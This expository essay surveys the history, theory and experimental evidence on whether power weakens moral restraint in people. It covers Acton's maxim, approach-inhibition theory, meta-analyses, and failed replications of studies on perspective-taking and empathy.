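# Whether gaining power erodes moral restraint in humans, and what this suggests for a powerful AI

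## What does it mean to say that power corrupts?

"Power corrupts" is the claim that people who gain control over others become more willing to wrong them. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of it in experiments since the 1970s. The best-known wording comes from Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian and Liberal politician, who wrote to the historian Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887 that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The letter opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

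Acton was arguing about how to write history. He had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's *History of the Papacy* for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. The appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* records that he sent in the review as "the work of an enemy". Creighton, an Anglican priest, had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened. Acton answered that the popes of that period had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, officers and laws. He thought Creighton was giving popes and kings the benefit of the doubt, and he wanted historians to presume against them instead, with the presumption "increasing as the power increases". Because no court could try such people, he thought historians had to judge them.

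Acton wrote that power "tends to" corrupt, and claimed certainty only for absolute power. Later writers often drop the qualification. For example, Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, a review of the psychological research, quotes the line as "power corrupts". A single honest official would refute that version, but a tendency is compatible with many honest officials, so we have to ask how strong it is and in whom.

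The letter also makes several claims without separating them. Acton wrote that great men are almost always bad "even when they exercise influence and not authority", so on his account some of the badness exists before they hold office. He also claimed that authority corrupts them further and that rulers escape the law. These claims have different consequences for blame. Herbert Butterfield, a later historian, pointed out in a text reproduced by the online historiography library Eliohs that Acton's maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If the office corrupts the person who holds it, that person is partly its victim.

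### Power, status, authority and dominance

Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people need, relative to their control over yours. Magee and Galinsky (2008) define it similarly in *Social Hierarchy*, as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place, and has less of it if they could find a similar project elsewhere. In their critical review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis find this definition too narrow, because a charismatic leader can move followers without controlling anything they need. They define power as having the discretion and means to enforce one's will over others. The narrower definition still fits the common experimental methods, which either give one person control over another's outcomes or ask people to recall having such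 control.

Power is easy to confuse with status, authority and dominance. Suppose a clerk in a university expenses office can delay a famous professor's reimbursement for a month. The clerk has power over the professor in that matter, even though the professor has status, which is respect given by others, and the clerk may have very little. The clerk's power is also authority, because it comes with the post and will pass to the next clerk. Dominance is behaviour aimed at gaining power over others. A colleague who talks over everyone and gives orders that nobody asked for is being dominant, but may have no power at all.

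Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which people with more status treated others more fairly and people with more power treated them less fairly. The two also interact. A study summarised by the Kellogg School of Management (2011) found that people in roles with power but little respect, like the clerk, tended to demean others. A study that compares "high-ranking" with "low-ranking" people without separating power from respect could therefore miss an effect of either one.

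### Two kinds of restraint

Researchers usually call a powerful person corrupt if they use power for private gain, or break shared norms to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. Such a person's moral restraint has failed. Moral restraint means holding back from something that would benefit you because it would wrong or harm others.

In his reply to Acton four days later, Creighton conceded several points and then asked whether people in his own day were tolerant out of moral virtue, or only because they recognized "a necessity arising from an equilibrium of parties". He suspected the second. He named two secular writers of the time and said he was not quite sure how they would treat him if they were in a majority.

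His question separates two kinds of restraint that look identical from outside. Internalised restraint persists when no one can punish, reward or observe the agent. Dependence-based restraint lasts only as long as the agent needs other people's cooperation or fears their response. The expenses clerk who pays every honest claim on time may think it wrong to sit on other people's money, or may know that the professor would complain to the dean. As long as the dean reads complaints, an observer can't tell from the clerk's conduct which reason explains it.

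Having more power over people means, by definition, depending on them less. Restraint that comes from depending on others should therefore weaken as power grows, even if the person's character stays the same. In ordinary life it seldom disappears, because weaker people can join forces. Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) argue in *A reciprocal influence model of social power* that subordinates' ability to form alliances imposes important demands on those above them. We could see how much of a person's restraint was internalised only if they no longer needed anyone, and very few people have ever been in that position.

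### Four explanations of bad conduct by the powerful

Suppose that powerful people do behave worse than others. There are at least four reasons why they might.

One meaning is that holding power changes what people notice, feel and want, so that a decent person becomes less decent. Guinote's review argues that power alters people's motivation, thought and self-control, as well as letting them act at will. She writes that scientists and philosophers have long held that it does only the second. The leading account of how power changes people is approach-inhibition theory, according to which having power turns people towards rewards and action, while lacking it turns them towards threats and caution.

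Another view is that power brings out what was already there. Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at Arizona State University, compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026): "It enhances or ignites what would normally be there." Sturm and Antonakis give a reason to expect this. A position with a lot of discretion puts few constraints on its holder's behavior, so personality accounts for more of it. This view overlaps with the previous one, since Guinote's own theory is that power changes people largely by intensifying whichever of their goals are active at the time.

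Corruptible people may also be more likely to seek power. Sturm and Antonakis recount that Plato wanted rulers chosen with care because he thought people who pursue power for its own sake are easily corrupted. On this view, the powerful already differed from other people before they gained power, so the difference is a selection effect.

Finally, power may remove the need to behave well. In this account, people keep their ordinary self-interest in check because they depend on others and have to care how they react. Once power ends that dependence, a person can behave worse without having changed or having been secretly cruel.

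The explanations make different predictions about a world in which a lottery hands out power.

| Explanation | What happens when a lottery hands out power | What happens if the winners must answer for their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | Winners behave worse than losers on average, including winners who behaved well before | Some of the difference remains |
| Power brings out what was there | Winners drift apart: selfish ones get worse, considerate ones get better, and the average may not move | Winners become more alike again |
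| The corruptible seek power | Winners behave like losers | There is no difference for accountability to remove |
| Power removes the need to behave | Winners behave worse, mostly where nobody can see them or hit back | Most of the difference disappears |

Assigning power by lottery rules out only the selection effect. If the winners still behave worse than the losers, something about having power is responsible. To find out what, researchers would also need to measure the winners' character before the draw and their conduct with and without an audience. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a greedy person might seek office, become greedier in it, and by then have nobody left who could object.

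Some societies have filled offices by lot. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, describes how classical Athens chose its council, judges and magistrates this way, and how Venice alternated lotteries with votes to choose its chief magistrate, the Doge. From 1718 the University of Basel drew new professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three, to keep powerful families from placing their own candidates. Berger and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups got their leaders by competition, by lot, or by lot from among the best competitors. Overconfident leaders who owed their position partly to chance misused it less than overconfident leaders who won theirs by competition alone.

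The comparison is between overconfident people and other overconfident people, so the difference is hard to attribute to who was selected. Berger and colleagues argue that winning a contest confirms these people's belief that they are exceptional. If so, a lottery removes both the selection effect and the feeling of having earned the position, and experiments that assign power at random may understate its effect on people who fought for it.

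### How researchers study power

The oldest of the common laboratory methods is to assign people roles. In one experiment that Guinote describes, participants assessed applicants for an internship. The experimenters told some participants that their opinion would count for 30 per cent of the final decision and told the rest that it would count for nothing. In other studies, a participant plays a manager on fixed pay and rates the work of "subordinates", whose pay depends on the rating.

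The power recall task is cheaper to run. People write about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or something neutral such as what they did yesterday. Then they make a decision or take a test. Nobody gains any actual power. In principle this is useful because participants depend on others as much as before, so any change in their behaviour must come from the feeling of power and not from losing a reason to behave well. Sturm and Antonakis object that the instructions reveal the purpose of the study.

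Sturm and Antonakis prefer economic games with real money. In the dictator game, the experimenter picks one participant at random to divide a sum with a passive partner, usually anonymously. The partner cannot refuse or retaliate, so the amount the divider gives is a fair measure of internalised restraint, though an imperfect one because people still know they are in a study. Experimenters can increase the divider's power by adding partners or options, such as one that pays the divider more but destroys money belonging to the group. Guinote writes that the various ways of creating power in the laboratory generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that such agreement would not show that the effects of merely feeling powerful are real.

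Outside the laboratory, researchers use surveys to compare managers with their subordinates, or to ask employees how much power they have and how they behave. The people surveyed have held power for years, over things that matter. But managers are not chosen at random, so a difference between them and their subordinates could come from being a manager or from the kind of person who becomes one.

A natural experiment avoids part of this problem. It uses an event outside the researcher's control that assigns power almost by chance, such as an election decided by a few votes, and compares the narrow winners with the narrow losers. But both groups ran for office, so the comparison only shows how power affects people who want it, who may respond differently from other people.

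A few statistical terms recur in all of this work. Random assignment means that chance decides who gets power and who does not, so that the two groups are alike on average before the experiment begins. An effect size states how large a difference is. The usual measure, *d*, is the gap between two group averages in units of standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically lie from their group's average:

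*d* = (average of the powerful group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If people with power keep an average of £7 out of £10, people without it keep an average of £6, and the standard deviation is £2, then *d* is 0.5. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Because *d* compares averages, it would be zero if power made half of a group meaner and the other half equally more generous. Researchers therefore also look for moderators, which are traits or circumstances that change the size or direction of an effect.

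A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value. An interval for *d* from −0.1 to 1.1 is compatible with both no effect and a very large one, and small studies often produce intervals this wide. In a replication, researchers repeat an earlier study with new participants to see whether they get the same result.

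*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of the outcomes of power. It combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants, and finds the theory well supported. Pooling so many results reduces the uncertainty that comes from small samples, but it does not remove flaws that many of the studies share. The bolder behaviour that the meta-analysis links to power includes helping others and speaking up as well as aggression and sexual harassment, so acting more freely does not always mean acting badly.

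## How might having power loosen a person's restraint?

In 2003, the American psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed approach-inhibition theory, which explains how powerful people behave by what usually happens to them.

Power brings more rewards and fewer threats. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) explains that powerful people have resources they can use for their own benefit and can usually act without interference. People with little power have less to lose but are easier to punish, so they have to watch how others react to them. For example, a head of department can just book a trip to a conference, while her temporary assistant, who wants his contract renewed, first has to work out whether she would mind if he asked to go.

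Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson argued that these circumstances act on two systems that the psychologist Jeffrey Gray had described. The behavioural approach system responds to signs of reward and moves a person to pursue it. The behavioural inhibition system works like an alarm. When there are signs of punishment, it interrupts whatever the person is doing and makes them vigilant and uneasy. According to the theory, having power activates the approach system and lacking power activates the inhibition system. As Guinote summarises it, the theory makes predictions about attention, feeling, thinking and behaviour:

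| | Having power | Lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Drawn to rewards | Drawn to threats |
| Feeling | More positive emotion | More negative emotion |
| Thinking | Automatic: quick and effortless | Controlled: slow and deliberate |
| Behaviour | Disinhibited | Inhibited |

Disinhibition means acting on impulses or goals one would otherwise hold back. It matters for morality because behaving well often involves stopping oneself. If a person stops only because they fear how someone will react, power should weaken that restraint even where the fear is still justified. For example, a newly promoted manager might snap at a rude client she used to humour, although he can still take his business elsewhere. On the rival view that power simply removes the need to behave well, she would go on humouring him, because she needs him as much as before.

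The theory explains less about internalised restraint. Someone who finds cheating repugnant is not responding to a threat, so becoming less sensitive to threats should make little difference to them. But quick, automatic thinking leaves less time for second thoughts, including moral ones.

### A theft or a rescue

Disinhibition can also make people behave better. In *Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark*, Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong propose a single model of power, alcohol and anonymity. In this model, when a person's possible responses to a situation compete, the inhibition system makes the person hesitate. Power, alcohol and anonymity each make the competing responses less noticeable, in different ways. The inhibition system then stays inactive, and the person carries out whichever response was strongest, whether good or bad.

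Galinsky gave Live Science the example of hearing someone scream in a dark alley. Even a good person might normally hesitate before rushing in, because they want to help but are afraid of getting hurt. Someone who feels powerful should think less about getting hurt, and go. Now suppose this person walks past an open cash box in an empty office. If they want the money, and only the thought of the owner or the police normally stops them, the same loss of hesitation leads them to steal it, but it has no such effect if taking the money never occurs to them.

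*On the benign qualities of behavioral disinhibition* (2011) applies similar reasoning to people who receive more than they deserve. When a boss or coworker gives someone an unfairly large reward, the social pressure is to accept it and be pleased, while most people's own values push them to object. The paper argues that disinhibition can therefore reduce people's pleasure in the reward. This argument depends on most people being fair-minded. To predict what a disinhibited person will do, we need to know which response is strongest in them, which depends on the situation as well as their character.

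### Three experiments on power and action

*From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) tested the theory's most basic claim, that power makes people more likely to act at all.

In the first experiment, 32 students and university staff came to the laboratory in groups of two or three and filled in a leadership questionnaire. The experimenters said that one person in each group would manage the others while they built a Lego model. The manager would direct the work, evaluate the builders and decide how to split a $15 bonus with them. The experimenters had chosen the managers at random, but told each one that their answers showed they were best suited to the job.

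Before the building began, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack, supposedly as part of a different study. The player's cards added up to 16 and the dealer was showing a 10. A player in this position usually loses, but taking another card improves the odds. More than two thirds of professional players still decline one. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. If the roles made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100 (*p* = 0.04), which is below psychologists' usual threshold of 5 in 100 for statistical significance. The groups were so small that the result would have missed this threshold if one more manager had declined the card.

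Another 17 people played the same hand without any role, and 59 per cent of them took a card, almost the same proportion as among the subordinates. This suggests that being a manager made people bolder and that being a subordinate did not make them more timid. But the managers also believed they had earned their position, so flattery may explain some of the difference. Galinsky and colleagues also worried that the managers might have thought managers ought to be decisive, or been too busy planning the Lego task to think about the cards.

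To deal with these problems, the researchers switched to the power recall task, with 66 undergraduates. To reinforce the feeling of having or lacking power, the high-power group then divided tickets for a $300 restaurant lottery between themselves and another participant, while the low-power group guessed how someone else would divide them. Each participant worked at a desk with a fan blowing straight at them, and nobody had told them whether they could touch it. A discreetly placed camera recorded what they did. Among the 59 participants with usable recordings, 18 of 26 in the high-power group moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 14 of 33 in the low-power group (*p* = 0.04).

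The essays about having power described more action than the others, so perhaps writing about action made people act. To check this, the researchers had coders rate the essays. Participants who described having more power were more likely to deal with the fan, while those who described more action were less likely to do so, after accounting for the amount of power. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it could not show whether power made people bolder or lack of power held them back.

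The third experiment came closest to a moral choice. The researchers asked 155 business students to write about having power, lacking power or what they had done the day before. The students then played one of two games, each with two rounds. In one, they shared a pool of 1,000 points and could each take up to 10 points per round. In the other, the pool started 1,000 points in debt, and each student received 10 points per round and chose how many to give back. Points improved a student's chances in a lottery for a $50 gift certificate, but nobody could win if the group emptied the first pool or failed to pay off the debt in the second, which would happen if everyone was selfish. Being selfish meant taking points in the first game but doing nothing in the second.

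| What students wrote about | Average points taken per round | Average points given per round |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 7.20 | 5.38 |
| Yesterday | 6.70 | 4.14 |
| Lacking power | 6.33 | 3.84 |

When the researchers combined the games, students who had recalled having power took or gave significantly more points than either of the other groups. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power leads to action whether the action helps or harms others. They suggested that both results could reflect freedom from social norms, since people are expected not to take too much but also to look after their own interests.

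But when they analysed the games separately, only the increase in giving was statistically significant. The gap between the high-power and neutral groups works out at about *d* = 0.55 for giving and 0.24 for taking. The evidence that feeling powerful makes people generous is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them greedy. Each group had only about 26 students, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in taking.

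### Rival theories

Under other theories, power changes people, but these theories differ about what it changes. Suppose a manager is trying to finish a budget next to a tray of cakes meant for the whole office. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that she will eat more cakes than she would have before her promotion, because power has made her more sensitive to rewards and less worried about what her colleagues will think.

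Susan Fiske, another American psychologist, published a theory of power as control in 1993, which concerns how much attention people pay to each other. We watch the people we depend on closely because we need to predict what they will do. Powerful people pay less attention to those below them because they don't depend on them or are busy with other things, and sometimes because they have dominant personalities and don't want to make the effort. On this theory, the manager may not notice that her assistant hasn't had a cake, but there is no reason to expect her to be hungrier, or more likely to take a blackjack card when she is alone at a computer. The theory also suggests that she would start paying attention to her assistant again if she came to depend on him.

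Guinote agrees with Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson that power activates the approach system, but thinks they put too much weight on pleasure. In her account, power makes people pursue whichever goal is most important to them at the time and ignore distractions. That goal usually comes from their job or long-standing inclinations, and pleasures like food and sex come second. A manager working on a budget should therefore ignore a plate of cakes, unless she is so hungry that eating has become her main goal. If this is right, the people most at risk from a powerful person are those who stand in the way of that person's goals. For example, an ambitious official might refuse a bribe but still evict a village to build a dam.

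Pamela Smith and Yaacov Trope argued in 2006 that power makes people feel more distant from others, which leads them to think more abstractly and focus on the gist of a situation. Experiments have linked abstract thinking to better self-control, so this theory also predicts that the manager will resist the cakes, in this case because she is thinking about the long term.

Heller, Borsay and Ullrich (2017), in *Social power and dimensions of self-control*, pointed out that the approach-inhibition and social distance theories make opposite predictions about power and self-control, and that published experiments supported both. They suggested that there might be two kinds of self-control, and that power might help people start difficult tasks and keep going while making it harder for them to stop themselves from doing something.

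To test this, they randomly assigned 95 women to act as the interviewer or the applicant in a mock job interview. The interviewer's evaluation affected the applicant's chance of winning a bonus. The researchers then measured the women's persistence by having them squeeze a handgrip for as long as they could and practise a frustrating puzzle with magazines and an iPad within reach. They measured the women's ability to hold back by giving them an attention test in which they had to avoid crossing out the wrong letters, and by asking them to keep a straight face during funny, frightening and boring films.

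The interviewers felt much more powerful than the applicants (*d* = 1.15), but the two groups did almost equally well on all four tasks (the largest difference was *d* = 0.08). For example, interviewers averaged 10.4 attempts at the puzzle and applicants 10.5. Heller and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and designed the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.64. They concluded that any real effect was probably smaller than that, and that earlier studies had probably exaggerated it. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include modest effects in either direction, so we cannot tell from this study which theory is right. But the results are evidence against the idea that an ordinary experience of power causes a large loss of self-control.

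### What the meta-analyses found

In a large meta-analysis that supported the theory overall, Sabey and colleagues found that power is linked more strongly to the approach side of the theory than to the inhibition side. Having power increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. Attention, thinking and emotion all helped explain how power leads to behaviour, with emotion playing the largest part. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, people with power reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it reported more fear, nervousness and distress.

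This is a problem for theories that explain the effects of power mainly through attention or abstract thinking, and it is hard to reconcile with Guinote's view that good feelings are not central. But it is hard to establish that emotion causes the behaviour. Researchers can randomly assign power but not the emotions that follow, so something else could cause both the good mood and the bold behaviour. In the points experiment, Galinsky and colleagues found no significant difference in students' mood between the groups, and controlling for mood hardly changed the effect of power. However, they measured mood with a single question and only after the game.

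*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (2025), the final version of a smaller meta-analysis by Wei and Jiao, covers 154 papers in Chinese and English from 2003 to 2023. They report their results as correlations, which measure how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1. Psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. After correcting for measurement error, Wei and Jiao found a correlation of 0.20 between power and approach behaviour, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4. The correlation between power and inhibited behaviour was −0.14.

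Results vary widely around these averages. Wei and Jiao estimated that in 80 per cent of settings the true correlation between power and approach behaviour lies between −0.14 and 0.51, so in some settings more powerful people are less bold. Culture accounts for part of this variation. The link between feeling powerful and approach behaviour was stronger in countries where people are more willing to accept unequal power, such as China and Malaysia, than in countries such as the Netherlands and the United States.

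It also matters whether people have power or just feel that they do. Wei and Jiao distinguished objective power, which comes with a position such as chief executive, from subjective power, a person's sense of being able to influence others. They counted power recall tasks and laboratory role-plays as subjective. Approach behaviour had a correlation of 0.23 with subjective power but only 0.09 with objective power. When they separated the two statistically, objective power made people bolder only to the extent that it made them feel powerful. Its direct effect was to increase inhibited behaviour, which is the opposite of what approach-inhibition theory predicts.

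Wei and Jiao suggest that some people in high positions behave as if they had little power because they do not realise how much they have. But executives who score high on inhibited behaviour may be generous rather than timid, because Wei and Jiao's category includes helping, donating to charity and trusting others as well as silence and withdrawal.

The finding is also fragile. It comes from only five samples with 2,708 people. Studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished, which is called publication bias. Researchers sometimes check for it by calculating how many such studies would cancel out a result. The rule Wei and Jiao used requires at least 35 for five samples, and the figure for this result was 15. Most of their other results passed easily. For the overall link between power and approach behaviour, the rule required 975 and the figure was 8,620. This check assumes that the missing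 studies found no effect on average, so it is too lenient if some of them found the opposite.

Support for the theory depends partly on how researchers classify helping. Wei and Jiao put ordinary helping under inhibition, but put cooperation and conspicuous generosity under approach. They found a correlation of −0.07 between power and the considerate kinds of inhibited behaviour, too small to distinguish from zero, but Sabey's review linked power to more helping. If researchers can count helping as approach when it rises with power and as inhibition when it falls, neither result can count against the theory.

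Evidence for approach-inhibition theory does not by itself show that power makes people immoral. Power can also disinhibit people in harmless ways, such as taking a blackjack card or moving a fan, and in helpful ones, such as a junior doctor challenging a surgeon's mistake. Wei and Jiao found a correlation of 0.19 between power and harmful approach behaviour, but a slightly higher one, 0.21, between power and constructive approach behaviour such as speaking up and sharing knowledge. Their harmful category also mixes aggression, cheating and corruption with competing against colleagues and companies investing too much. Showing that power weakens moral restraint requires an experiment in which people can benefit themselves at someone else's expense, and those with power do so more often.

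## Do powerful people notice less of what others think and feel?

People usually have to realise that they would hurt someone before they can hold back. Power could therefore weaken restraint by making people less aware of others, without making them greedier. This would follow from Fiske's theory that people stop paying attention to those they no longer depend on.

Being aware of others takes several abilities. Suppose a manager wants to move a weekly meeting to 6 p.m., when her assistant has to collect his daughter from nursery. To see the change from his viewpoint, she has to remember that he has commitments she knows nothing about. To read his emotion, she has to notice that his smile is forced when he agrees. She might do both and still not be moved by his difficulty. Psychologists often use "cognitive empathy" for seeing another person's viewpoint and reading their emotions, and "emotional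 empathy" for being moved by those emotions. *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes the first as understanding what someone else feels and the second as feeling with and for them.

A manager who never considers her assistant's viewpoint doesn't know she has a reason to hold back. If she also misses his forced smile, she loses her chance to correct the mistake. A manager who sees his difficulty but doesn't care knows she is causing trouble and has one less reason to stop. She might still hold back if she thinks the change would be unfair, or if she needs him to stay in the job.

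People can use their understanding of others to hurt them as well as to help them. A blackmailer, for example, has to know what his victim fears. So a finding that power impairs this understanding would be evidence that powerful people do more harm by accident, but would not show they had become more willing to do harm.

### The letter E and the sarcastic email

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld, 2006) contains the best-known experiments on power and seeing other people's viewpoints. In one of them, people did the power recall task and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards for anyone facing them, or to read correctly for others. Guinote reports that people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it from their own point of view than people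 who had recalled lacking it.

In another experiment, 42 students did the recall task and then read a story about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. Afterwards, the colleague emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students rated how sincere the email would seem to the friend, who had no reason to suspect sarcasm. Those who had recalled having power gave lower ratings, as if they had forgotten that the friend did not know the meal had been bad.

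In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the email experiment at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. They had asked the original researchers for materials and advice.

| | Original study | Many Labs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 2,969 |
| Average sincerity rating after recalling power | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Average sincerity rating after recalling lack of power | 4.84 | 3.80 |
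| Effect size (*d*) | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.12 to 1.41 | −0.04 to 0.11 |

The new interval rules out even an effect that psychologists would call small. About one sample in twenty produced a significant result in the predicted direction, and people who wrote longer essays about power responded no differently. On average, people who recalled having power gave almost the same ratings in both studies, while people who recalled lacking power gave much lower ones in the replication. The original study had only 42 students, so the most likely explanation for the difference it found is that its low-power group happened to contain people who gave high ratings.

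The letter E experiment has replicated little better. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the online American results leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the samples, the odds ratio comparing the two groups' odds of a self-centred E was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The interval is compatible with a modest effect in either direction, but not with one that doubles or halves the odds.

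These replications cover only part of the 2006 paper. Galinsky and his co-authors also ran a second experiment on privileged knowledge (Experiment 2b) and one on recognising emotions (Experiment 3), and they reported a separate link between personality measures of power and less perspective-taking. FORRT's replication atlas lists Many Labs 3 as the only replication of *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. The atlas is incomplete, since it omits Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk's work, but no one appears to have tried to replicate Experiments 2b and 3. Experiment 3 matters more because it concerns a different ability. People who had recalled having power were less accurate than a control group at judging other people's expressions.

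Other research on reading emotions is divided. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, cites evidence that powerful people are also worse at identifying emotions from tone of voice. But in experiments reported in 2009, Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues found that giving people power made them more sensitive to others. Guinote concludes that the evidence on accuracy is mixed, and that powerful people do worse mainly in studies of live interaction. In a live conversation people have to choose to pay attention, whereas in studies that use photographs of faces, the experimenter tells them to. Subordinates may also hide their feelings from a boss, which would make the boss look less perceptive than she is.

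### Hearing about someone else's pain

Being moved by another person's suffering is more closely related to moral restraint than recognizing that suffering accurately. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) studied this emotional response in conversations between strangers in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They asked 118 American students how much power they generally had in their relationships, using statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". They then paired the students face to face and had them tell each other about something that had caused them great pain in the past five years. Nearly a third talked about death or serious illness, and others described break-ups or their parents' divorce.

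Among listeners who felt less powerful, distress was 0.36 standard deviations higher when the talker's distress was one standard deviation higher. Among listeners who felt more powerful, the figure was −0.02, or practically zero. The pattern for compassion was similar, with figures of 0.31 for less powerful listeners and −0.19 for more powerful ones, though the second was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Coders who watched the recordings rated the stories told to the more powerful listeners as slightly more intense, so milder stories don't explain the difference.

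Van Kleef and colleagues also recorded the listeners' heartbeats. As the talker's distress rose, the more powerful listeners showed a change in heart rhythm that usually accompanies efforts to calm down. They may have been trying to limit how much the other person's pain affected them, although the same change accompanies other kinds of self-control.

Nobody in these conversations had power over anybody else. The researchers measured a general feeling of being influential, and people who have it may differ from others in many ways, such as being more confident, or having enough friends already and taking less interest in a stranger. The result therefore fits a selection effect as well as it fits the idea that power dulls compassion. Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge that only random assignment could separate the two explanations.

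Later studies of whether power reduces empathy for pain have had conflicting results. The Cambridge thesis *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023) reports that powerful participants were less empathetic in five studies, and that the size of the effect depended on their personalities. In the first two studies, people looked at photographs of a needle going into someone's hand, and those with a greater sense of power responded with less empathy. In the next two, the researcher randomly made some people managers and others subordinates before showing them the same photographs. But Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) recorded brain waves after the power recall task for *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, and did not find that power directly reduced the response to others' pain.

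The most careful recent test found no significant difference in empathic concern, which means feeling for someone in trouble, between people in a powerful group and people in a powerless one. Cummins published it in 2025 as a preregistered replication of a 2011 study by Woltin and colleagues, *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*. Preregistration means that researchers commit to their plan before collecting data, so they cannot choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. FORRT's atlas entry for the original study records the replication's result, with 136 people in the powerful group and 129 in the powerless group. A study of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.35, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not a medium one.

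Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, found a very large effect instead. They gave 146 Chinese students the power recall task and asked how sensitive they felt to other people's emotions at that moment. Students who had recalled having power rated themselves much less sensitive than those who had recalled lacking it (*d* = 1.45). But the same task had only a moderate effect on how powerful the students felt (*d* = 0.55). If the task lowered these sensitivity ratings only by making students feel powerful, it should not have affected the ratings more than it affected feelings of power. Imprecise measurement could explain only a little of the gap.

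Something else in the essays must have affected the ratings. The low-power group had written about being controlled by someone or depending on them, which may have made them think about that person's moods. The study had no neutral group, so powerlessness may have raised empathy while power had no effect. Also, the students rated their own sensitivity, and people who have just described being in charge may simply be less inclined to call themselves sensitive.

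### Power and motor resonance

Many popular claims that power damages empathy come from an experiment published in 2014 by Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi, which looked for the effect of power in the brain. In the KMUW radio report *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013), the journalist summed up Obhi's explanation as "Power fundamentally changes how the brain operates."

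The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* reports that the researchers randomly assigned people to the high-power, low-power or neutral version of the power recall task, then used transcranial magnetic stimulation while everyone watched a video of someone squeezing a rubber ball. In this method, a coil against the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, making a hand muscle twitch. Electrodes on the skin measure the muscle's electrical response. Because the pulse is always equally strong, a larger response means that the motor cortex was more ready to produce a movement when the pulse arrived.

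This readiness typically increases when people watch someone else use the same muscle, an effect researchers call motor resonance. Hogeveen and colleagues found less motor resonance in people who had recalled having power than in people who had recalled lacking it. The sample was small, and The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported that scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more people.

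Obhi's laboratory later ran a similar study with Instagram users. *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019) compared "leaders", who had more followers than accounts they followed, with "followers", for whom the reverse was true. The followers' muscle response was on average 13.9 per cent larger when they watched a hand squeezing a ball than when they watched a cross on a screen, while the leaders' was 26.2 per cent smaller.

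The difference is large (*d* = 1.15), but it comes from 14 followers and 13 leaders. The researchers had excluded 11 of the 38 people they recruited, mostly because their muscle signals were unclear. Having many followers is also closer to status than to power, and the researchers could not assign it at random. They recorded only one muscle, in the thumb, and had no comparison muscle that squeezing doesn't use, so it is hard to tell whether followers were mirroring the movement or were just more alert.

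Researchers have also tested whether power and status affect imitation, which may depend on the same process. Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, had people press a key with their index or middle finger when a number appeared, while a hand on the screen moved either the same finger or the other one. People are slower when the hand moves the other finger, because they tend to copy it. Two teams, working separately, ran five such experiments. Three varied the status or competence of the person on the screen, one gave participants power over that person in a card game, and one had participants write about power. None of this changed how much people copied, and the statistical tests favoured the conclusion of no effect.

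Farwaha and Obhi (2021) found the opposite, that people led to feel powerless were more prone to this interference than people led to feel powerful. Neither result settles whether Hogeveen and colleagues were right, because imitation and the muscle response may not measure the same thing, as Hétu, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Behavioral and TMS Markers of Action Observation Might Reflect Distinct Neuronal Processes*. The muscle response also depends on how researchers set up the equipment. In *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms*, Loporto, Holmes and colleagues (2013) found motor resonance only when they used weak pulses.

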